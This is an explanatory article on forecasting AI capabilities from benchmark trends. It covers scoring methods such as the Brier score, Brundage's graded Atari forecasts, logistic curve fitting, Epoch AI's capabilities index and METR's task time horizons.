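# Forecasting AI capabilities from yearly progress in deep learning

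## What is being forecast, and from what evidence?

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, such as a given amount of computing time or a given set of tools, regardless of how many people use it. Since the early 2010s, most of the evidence for these forecasts has come from deep learning, a branch of AI in which researchers publish thousands of papers a year and companies now release new models every few months. Forecasters look at what changed over the past year or several years and try to work out what comes next.

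Deep learning is a way of building software by training it on examples instead of writing out rules. The software is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of examples, a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the network's errors.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. Atari video games were a standard test in the 2010s because the game score serves as the reward. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

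Generative models learn the patterns in text, images, sound or video well enough to produce new examples. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece.

Robot manipulation means using mechanical arms and hands to grasp, sort, fold and assemble physical objects. A learned controller turns camera images and joint readings into movements. It must work despite friction, slipping objects and worn hardware, which simulations only partly reproduce.

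Researchers in all these areas use benchmarks to compare systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the state of the art is the best published score on it at a given date. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), the policy researcher Miles Brundage preferred the plural, "states of the art", because the best result on an ordinary consumer computer is a separate record from the best result on the world's largest cluster, and hand-tuning by experts can produce a third.

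Benchmarks saturate, meaning that scores get so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, came close to saturation within four years. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several models scored over 86% by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by human researchers.

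### Four targets

Forecasts of AI progress fall into four types. A score forecast gives a range for the best result on a particular benchmark by a given date, as Brundage's forecasts for Atari games in 2017 did. A milestone forecast gives a date, or a probability by a date, for one specific event, such as a program's first victory over the world chess champion. An ability forecast predicts when AI will have a broad ability that has no single accepted test, such as matching people at every intellectual task. A use forecast predicts how AI will be used outside the laboratory, such as how many firms will run a system or how much of a programmer's work it will take over.

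Ability forecasts are much harder to define precisely than score forecasts, which anyone can check against the year's papers, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". The two descriptions overlap so heavily that a good part of the 69-year gap probably comes from how respondents pictured the question. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' probabilities, avoid this vagueness by replacing the ability with a list of checkable conditions, which turns an ability forecast into a milestone forecast. The conditions are narrower than the ability and therefore easier to meet, and the platform's dates probably come out earlier for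 that reason.

A technology's use can lag far behind its capability. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may therefore both be right.

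### Why a benchmark score does not settle real-world use

Researchers have measured the gap between benchmark scores and practical ability in programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, a system must write a patch, which an automated grader then tests. A system that scores 60% has passed the tests on 60% of the problems, but it may not be able to resolve 60% of such problems in practice.

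METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested that reading. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Such decisions are noisy, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the ceiling, so if maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%.

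On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported problem.

For a forecaster, how fast approval rises matters more than its level. If approval rose exactly as fast as the score, a forecaster could subtract a constant from the score and keep extrapolating. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were state of the art at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to settle whether the gap is widening.

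The study also does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each and no reviewer's comments to respond to, whereas human developers normally revise. Better instructions might well have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, the result fits an earlier METR trial from early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. At that time, the best models could already resolve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

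### Three kinds of evidence

Past scores are the most direct evidence. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to them and extending it to a future date, and its best-known early success in AI concerns chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in the 1995 edition of their textbook. They extended the line and predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year. Chess suited the method unusually well because it had thirty years of results on one rating scale with no maximum. Leading AI benchmarks now often saturate within two years of release, which leaves a short series to fit. Extrapolation also assumes that whatever drove the past trend will continue, so it cannot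 predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

The inputs to research, which include computing power, training data, money and people, are a second source of evidence. According to Sarma and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models (the total number of arithmetic operations) has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, data or size, let a forecaster estimate the error of a model that nobody has trained yet. The forecast is weakest at the next step, because no known formula relates a lower error in predicting text to the ability to run a laboratory or repair a program.

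The inputs are also difficult to separate. Brundage described several ways hardware and algorithms interact. Faster chips allow larger networks, software lets many chips share one job, a more efficient algorithm reaches the same performance on less hardware, and cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. He cited a 2013 analysis in which the researcher Katja Grace found that algorithmic progress, across several domains, had contributed 50 to 100% as much to performance as hardware had.

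A decade later, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower progress would have been over the previous ten years with only half as much of any one of five inputs. On average, the researchers estimated that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. The averages were fairly close together, though, and individual answers varied widely, which counts against the common view that cheap computing explains nearly all progress. Nobody can check these estimates, because they concern a hypothetical decade.

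The remaining kind of evidence is expert judgement, which that survey already partly relies on. It is particularly useful for identifying promising research directions, because someone who follows a field closely may see that a method is about to work before any series of scores exists. The historical record is mixed. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Comparing this with Russell and Norvig's success would be unfair, because they were looking two years ahead with three decades of data. Experts as a group were also more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while the largest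 group, 42%, expected them to take more than 50.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reported that his predictions based on numerical trends did better than those based on a few optimistic experts or on the "hotness" of a field. The specialists whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted also favoured statistical methods, with judgement as a supplement, though only 12 people completed the final round of ratings. Even statistical forecasts require judgement, since somebody has to decide which curve to extend and how far.

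### How a forecast is scored

Comparisons of this sort require resolution, which means deciding by a stated rule whether each forecast came true. "A robot will fold 90 of 100 towels in a published test by 31 December" can be resolved, provided the forecaster also says what counts as folded, while "Robots will improve impressively" has no clear resolution.

The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities lay from the outcomes. With *p* for the probability, *o* for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and *N* for the number of forecasts, it is the mean squared difference:

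Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a benchmark's best score will pass 70 points this year, and a 60% chance that the towel-folding robot will succeed. The score passes 70 and the robot fails. The first forecast contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.40/2 = 0.20. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Because the errors are squared, misplaced confidence raises the score sharply. With 90% on the robot, the same forecaster would have scored 0.425.

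Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about four in five of them occur. Measuring calibration with any confidence takes dozens of forecasts, and two provide almost no evidence of it. A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Brundage noted that he could have improved his own score by adding near-certain predictions, such as that no human-level AI would appear within the year. Scores are therefore most informative when several people answer the same questions.

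### How progress tracking began

These forecasts require records, and until about a decade ago nobody kept them for the field as a whole. Brundage proposed a model in *Modeling Progress in AI* but collected no data. In his model, hardware, algorithms, training data and human effort drive performance, first on single tasks and then on broader abilities. He also wanted the model to account for human help, so that a result would count as less progress if an expert had to retune the system for every new task.

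In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, launched its AI Progress Measurement project. EFF wanted to know how much of the excitement about AI reflected real progress, and which systems would soon raise legal, political and safety questions. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collects scores on games, vision, speech and language from papers, review articles and specialist websites. It organises the scores by problem (such as recognising what a picture shows), metric (accuracy on a particular test) and measurement (one system's result at one time). The project has not been updated since 2017.

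Stanford's AI Index, which also began in 2017, is still published and has a broader scope. Its first edition counted academic papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings and media mentions, according to Stanford News (2017); Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), covers topics from research and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion.

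The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started the State of AI Report in 2018. Each edition covers the year's notable research, industry news and policy, and includes predictions that are graded in the next edition. Epoch AI, a research institute that began work in 2022, tracks training compute, benchmark results and algorithmic efficiency, the data needed for extrapolation. It also runs benchmarks itself, and its SWE-bench runs produced the patches that METR showed to the maintainers.

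## How is a one-year trend forecast made and scored?

To make a one-year trend forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values, states a range with a probability, and grades the result when the year ends. Miles Brundage did this publicly for Atari games, posting his predictions for 2017 in January of that year and reviewing them twelve months later. The grades depended at least as much on the wording of the questions as on the curve.

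### The Atari score

Researchers usually test a learning program on between 49 and 57 Atari games. Raw points are no use for comparing games, since a strong result may be twenty points in one and several hundred thousand in another. They therefore convert points into a human-normalised score:

Human-normalised score = 100 × (program's points − random play's points) / (human's points − random play's points)

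On this scale, random play scores 0%, and a professional game tester working for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scores 100%. If random play earns 200 points in a game, the tester earns 1,200 and the program earns 3,200, the program's score is (3,200 − 200)/(1,200 − 200), or 300%.

A single figure for all the games can be either the median or the mean, and the two differ greatly. Suppose a program scores 40%, 90%, 150%, 300% and 4,420% on five games. The median, the middle value, is 150%. The mean is 1,000%, mostly because of one game in which a machine can keep collecting points long after a person would have lost. At the start of 2017, the best published mean was 877%, several times the best median. Brundage forecast both but considered the median arguably more meaningful, because a single game can raise the mean so much.

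He also counted only programs that used the same hyperparameters on every game. Hyperparameters are the settings developers choose before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the network. A fresh copy of the program still learned each game separately, so a high median shows that one learning method works on many games, not that a single trained program can play them all.

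### From two curves to a range

In April 2016 Brundage drew two curves through the best past scores. A linear curve adds the same number of points every year, and an exponential curve grows by the same percentage. If a score rises from 100% to 150% in a year, the linear curve gives 200% for the next year and the exponential curve gives 225%. For the year after that, they give 250% and 338%. The choice of curve matters fairly little over a single year, which is one reason short forecasts are easier.

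In May he wrote that if Atari progress was fairly predictable, the best median would be around 190–250% by the end of the year, which was the range between his two curves. He didn't give the range a probability, so it has no Brier score.

When Brundage checked in January 2017, the results of two recent DeepMind papers were near the bottom and the top of the range, and he judged the forecast about right. But in the 2018 review, he put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% for a system whose developers had tuned the hyperparameters separately for each game. So the best result of 2016 under the same-settings rule probably fell short of the range.

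For 2017 he leaned towards the exponential curve, since only the higher of the two new results counted as the state of the art. He gave an 80% chance that the best median at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. This implies a 20% chance of a result between 300% and 400%, and a 20% chance of one below 300% or above 500%. The mean had already risen above the exponential curve he had drawn for it. He gave a 60% chance that it would end the year between 1,500% and 4,000%.

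He set all these ranges by eye. In the January 2017 post he pointed to a more careful method from research on other technologies, which calculates error bars from the number of data points and how much the rate of progress has varied in the past. With the handful of Atari results then available, those error bars would have been wide.

### A forecast that was true as worded

Late in 2017, Ape-X reached a median of 434%, inside both ranges. In Ape-X, many copies of the program play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. This takes a lot of computing power and many more frames of play than earlier systems had used. Among systems with resources comparable to those in the 2016 papers, the highest median Brundage knew of was 223%, well below 300%. It came from Rainbow, a program that combined several recent improvements to one learning algorithm.

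Brundage had asked the Atari specialist Marc Bellemare to help with the grading. Bellemare agreed that the Ape-X results were the best available, but thought the comparison with earlier papers partly measured how much computing power researchers had obtained. If compute had been held equal, he would have judged that neither the median nor the mean forecast had come true. The high means also came from programs trained on about 300 million frames per game, when 100 or 200 million was typical.

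The forecast specified the best score and set no limit on resources, so Brundage was right to grade it true. Whether it was a good forecast depends on its purpose. The 434% score measures what a well-funded laboratory can achieve. Progress in learning methods is better measured by the change from about 150% to 223%, a gain of roughly half in a year, while the forecast required at least a doubling. A clause such as "after no more than 200 million frames of play per game" would have specified in advance which score to use.

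The grade for another Atari forecast depended on an unreported detail. Brundage gave a 70% chance that some program would match the score of A3C, an algorithm from 2016, with 5% as much data. Rainbow was the candidate, but neither Brundage nor Bellemare could readily find how many frames A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed about 320 million, which put Rainbow at 7–8% of A3C's data, so the forecast narrowly missed. After comparing two other papers, he revised the figure to about a billion, which made the forecast correct.

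### Recomputing the Brier score

Brundage made eight further forecasts for 2017. Some were about other tests of reinforcement learning, such as Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional environments, and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that a program seldom finds one by chance. Two were about transfer learning, in which a system uses what it has learned on one task to help with another. The table gives the squared error of each forecast, (*p* − *o*)².

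| Forecast for 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Atari median 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best Atari median 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best Atari mean 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Mean and median over 120% on Labyrinth | 60% | True | 0.16 |
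| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| The same, aided by either of two named methods | 60% | Not applicable | 0.36 in his formula |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| A3C's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |

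The squared errors add up to 2.6825, and dividing by twelve gives 0.224, which matches the 0.22 he reported. But the formula he printed contains an error. He had marked the forecast about two transfer-learning methods as not applicable and said it would not count, because it depended on the impressive result that never came. The formula still has three terms of (0.6 − 0)², although only two forecasts given a 60% probability, those on speech and StarCraft, turned out wrong. Without the extra term, the score is 2.3225/11, or 0.211.

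The disputed gradings affect the score much more than the correction does. If the three forecasts of Atari medians and means count as false, as Bellemare's compute-for-compute reading implies, the score rises to 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Brundage could have graded his StarCraft forecast more leniently, since a program using deep learning came fourth. Counting that forecast as a success lowers the score to 0.19. He also called the forecasts on human-level AI and AlphaGo "freebies", the second only in retrospect. The other nine forecasts average 0.257.

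His calibration was better than his Brier score suggests. The eleven probabilities add up to 7.75, so a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about eight of the events to happen, and seven did. He was right on three of the five forecasts he made at 60% and one of the three he made at 70%. These groups are far too small to establish much, and the forecasts were not all independent, because one result, from Ape-X, settled both forecasts of the median.

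### What the misses had in common

All four misses overestimated progress. Brundage attributed two of them, on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, to relying on a few experts who were optimistic about AI. He spent much of his time with people concerned about AI's effects on society, some of whom were concerned because they expected fast progress. He based the transfer-learning forecast on the subject's popularity in 2016. Popularity was a poor guide, since difficult and interesting problems often attract many researchers.

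By his own grading, the results support his preference for fitted trends. The three trend forecasts, which covered Atari medians and means, have an average squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.245 for the other eight. Graded at equal compute, however, the trend forecasts average 0.45 and are the worst of the set. The 2017 results therefore support trend-fitting only if gains from growing compute budgets count as progress.

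The direction of the misses is weak evidence because, as Brundage pointed out, some questions could miss in only one direction. The Montezuma's Revenge forecast, for example, required a score above 120% and set no upper limit, so a score of 1,000% would have counted as a success, not as a sign that he had been too cautious. The forecasts on speech, transfer learning and StarCraft had the same form. For such questions, how often the forecasts came true is more useful than the direction of the misses. Excluding AlphaGo, six of the forecasts required at least a stated amount of progress. Their probabilities add up to 3.9, so about four would be expected to come true, but two did. This weakly suggests overconfidence, although six questions are too few to rule out bad luck.

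Brundage did not think the form of the questions excused every error, and he planned to be somewhat more cautious. He also said he would rather overestimate AI than underestimate it, because he thought underestimating it was more dangerous. That may be a good reason to prepare early, but raising the probabilities because of it makes the forecast less accurate.

### Curves for scores with a ceiling

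Atari scores can rise far above 100%, although the fixed playing time must limit them eventually. Most language model benchmarks report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. A straight line through yearly scores of 60% and 80% reaches 100% the next year and 120% the year after. An exponential curve through the same scores passes 100% even sooner.

A logistic curve, also known as a sigmoid, avoids this. It starts nearly flat, steepens, and flattens again as it approaches the ceiling. With *s* for the share of correct answers and *t* for the date, the formula is:

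*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *b* sets how fast the curve rises and *a* where it lies in time. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *bt*

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which can be any real number even though the score itself must lie between 0% and 100%. A forecaster can convert each past score to log-odds, extend a straight line through those values, and convert the result back into a percentage.

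Equal steps in log-odds are very unequal steps in percentage points:

| Rise in score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | −3.892 | −3.178 | 0.714 |
| 10% to 20% | −2.197 | −1.386 | 0.811 |
| 10% to 12% | −2.197 | −1.992 | 0.205 |

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.714. That is close to the step from 10% to 20% and about three and a half times the step from 10% to 12%, even though 2% to 4% and 10% to 12% are both gains of two percentage points. The scale is symmetrical, so a rise from 96% to 98% is also a step of 0.714.

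The difference becomes large within a few years. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in its first year, and a forecaster extends each curve from there:

| Years after the 4% score | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 14% | 128% | 60% |

At low scores the exponential and logistic curves are almost the same, because *s*/(1 − *s*) is close to *s* when *s* is small. They separate as the score approaches the ceiling. At the same pace, a score of 50% would rise to 67%, 81% and 89% over three years. The yearly gain in points shrinks while the pace in log-odds stays constant, so smaller gains near the top of a benchmark do not by themselves show that progress is slowing.

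In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) attributes his underestimates partly to reading low scores in plain percentage points. In August 2025, he estimated that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and had often put his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the newer one. How far back the fitted data goes can matter as much as the shape of the curve.

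### Floors, ceilings and the beginning of a curve

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* uses a typical modern version of what Brundage did by eye. Epoch's researchers keep only the scores that were probably the best when published and rescale them so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They then fit a sigmoid to the scores by date and draw a band that should contain 90% of new results if the trend holds. They warn that the true uncertainty is larger, because the band does not allow for a change in the trend itself. The method also does not account for compute, data or anything else that drives the scores.

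Rescaling matters most at the ends of the curve. On a test with four answer options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a raw score of 30% represents very little ability. Errors in the answer key can also put the true maximum below 100%. If the maximum is 92%, a model at 90% can gain only two more points, but a curve with its ceiling at 100% allows for ten. Nobody knows the highest achievable score on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, so Epoch's researchers had to assume one. Their choice had little effect because the scores were still far below it.

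Forecasting is harder at the flat beginning of a sigmoid. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations scored no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and some did worse because they misunderstood the format of the questions. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. A forecaster who had only the earlier models' results could not have told from them when scores would begin to rise. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recommends extrapolation mainly for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For tasks they cannot yet do at all, the essay recommends more theoretical arguments, and it warns that a forecaster who only extrapolates will underestimate progress.

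### Calling the bend too early

Fitting a sigmoid to a measure without a known ceiling is riskier, because the forecaster must also estimate the ceiling from the data. METR's time horizon is one such measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR fitted an exponential curve and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models in METR's data. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and had already begun to slow.

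Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, and they checked both curves against the data used to fit them. They also fitted the raw horizons, while METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, a few recent models with horizons of hours outweigh all the early ones with horizons of seconds or minutes, so the curve mostly describes the last year or so of data.

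Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a slowdown. An apparently exponential curve can be the product of several sigmoids, one for each technology, with a new one rising as the last levels off. In their account, gains from larger models and more data began to level off in late 2024, and training models to reason step by step became the new source of growth. Growth then continues only as long as researchers keep finding new technologies. They presented all this to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and did not claim to know when growth would stop.

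Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model to appear after the sigmoid analysis departed sharply from the projected plateau. The essay compares this with official forecasts of solar power, which predicted a levelling-off year after year while installations kept growing. It suggests that someone with no model of what drives a trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. If the current trend is dated from 2019, the essay's formula gives a 1 − 7/8, or about 13%, chance that it ends within a year. The formula assumes complete ignorance of the causes, which nobody forecasting AI really has, but the figure is a useful check on anyone who is confident that progress is already levelling off.

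### How predictable have benchmark scores been?

*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), by David Owen of Epoch AI, is the best-known early test of these methods on language models. Owen used training compute in place of the date and covered eleven model architectures. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained on about ten times as much compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, his predictions of the average score across tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average. His predictions for individual tasks were off by 18 points on average, which was still better than chance. Averages are easier to predict because a task that improves unexpectedly early partly offsets one that improves late.

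The forecast errors Owen measured apply when the forecaster already knows how much compute the next model will use. Someone forecasting by date must predict that too. Sarma and colleagues report that compute grows four- to sixfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold increase in Owen's test would take 15 to 20 months, slightly longer than a one-year forecast covers.

Later work has confirmed that performance on individual tasks is hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on whether a model's error in predicting text also predicts its score on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation of the scores, the relationship was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a much firmer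 link among models trained on the same data. Such models tend to have the same capabilities if they have the same error, even when their size and design differ. Competing companies train on different data, so this helps a laboratory planning its own next model more than an outsider predicting the whole field.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether a sigmoid fitted to one generation of models still holds for the next. The researchers used thousands of openly available models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid to models from one period, relating compute to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then counted how many models from the next period scored above the curve. If the curve still held, about 2% would.

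The share stayed within two percentage points of that target on four of the benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. Too many of the newer models beat the old curve on a set of hard competition mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions. More flexible curves did no better than the sigmoid. The test was mild, since most of the periods lasted only three months and Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Even so, a curve fitted to the earlier mathematics scores was soon too low, because developers were getting better results from the same amount of training compute.

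## How are different years and benchmarks put on one scale?

Results from different years can go on one scale if some models have taken both the older and newer tests, because those models' scores show how much harder the newer tests are. Without this overlap, each series ends when its benchmark saturates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI models to show how a benchmark can fail to distinguish between models. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The later o1 and o3 would probably come close to 100% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

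The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. METR's time horizon instead uses a single collection of tasks, which take people from a second to more than a day of work.

### The model behind the ECI

Ho and colleagues assume that each AI model has a single ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is:

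score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

This is the logistic curve used earlier for scores with a ceiling, but it uses the gap between ability and difficulty instead of the date. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard, since a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. It is shallow if the benchmark mixes easy questions with very hard ones. The formula does not include release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in ability over time comes from the benchmark scores.

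Suppose there are three models, X, Y and Z, and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 1. Easy has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

On Easy, X's 50% has log-odds of 0 and Y's 88% has log-odds of about 2, so their abilities are 0 and 2. Y's 27% on Hard has log-odds of about −1, so Hard's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 3. Z's 73% on Hard has log-odds of about 1, so Z's ability is one unit above Hard's difficulty, at 4. X and Z are therefore four units apart, a comparison that is possible because Y took both tests. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 5% for X on Hard and 98% for Z on Easy.

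These results depend heavily on the assumed slopes. If Hard had a slope of 2, the same four scores would put Hard at 2.5 and Z at 3. Determining which slope is right requires a second shared model. If Z took Easy and scored 98%, that would support a slope of 1 and an ability of 4, while a score of 95% would support a slope of 2 and an ability of 3. A difference of three percentage points on an almost saturated test would therefore change Z's estimated ability by a whole unit, and a few faulty questions could account for that difference.

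With real data there are far more overlaps, and no set of values reproduces every score exactly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

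The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's published index applies the same method to newer data and rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

### What the fitted scale looks like

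On the WinoGrande scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ho and colleagues concede that these figures mean little by themselves and suggest comparing them with the scores of familiar models. For example, the smaller reasoning model o1-mini is above GPT-4 by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

The predictions fit well on benchmarks with many scores. They account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit is weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think this leads the method to somewhat overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. A forecaster who uses the method to estimate how much a model must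 improve to pass such a benchmark will probably get a figure that is too high.

The method resembles item response theory, which designers of educational tests use to estimate people's ability from their answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, because many benchmarks do not publish results for individual questions. This let them include more tests, but it makes the index depend on how developers group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), so some differences in score come from the testing and not from the models.

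### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no usable human times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.

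An AI model then attempts each task several times, and software marks most attempts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for the task's length, the probability of success is:

*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

The fit gives each model two numbers, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Some tasks come in families of up to 20 similar ones, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

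Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6, which means the success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer. On that curve the model would succeed on 98% of one-minute tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is more useful for deciding which tasks to delegate without checking.

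In January, METR (2026) warned that people often overstate the precision of these estimates and misread what they measure. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

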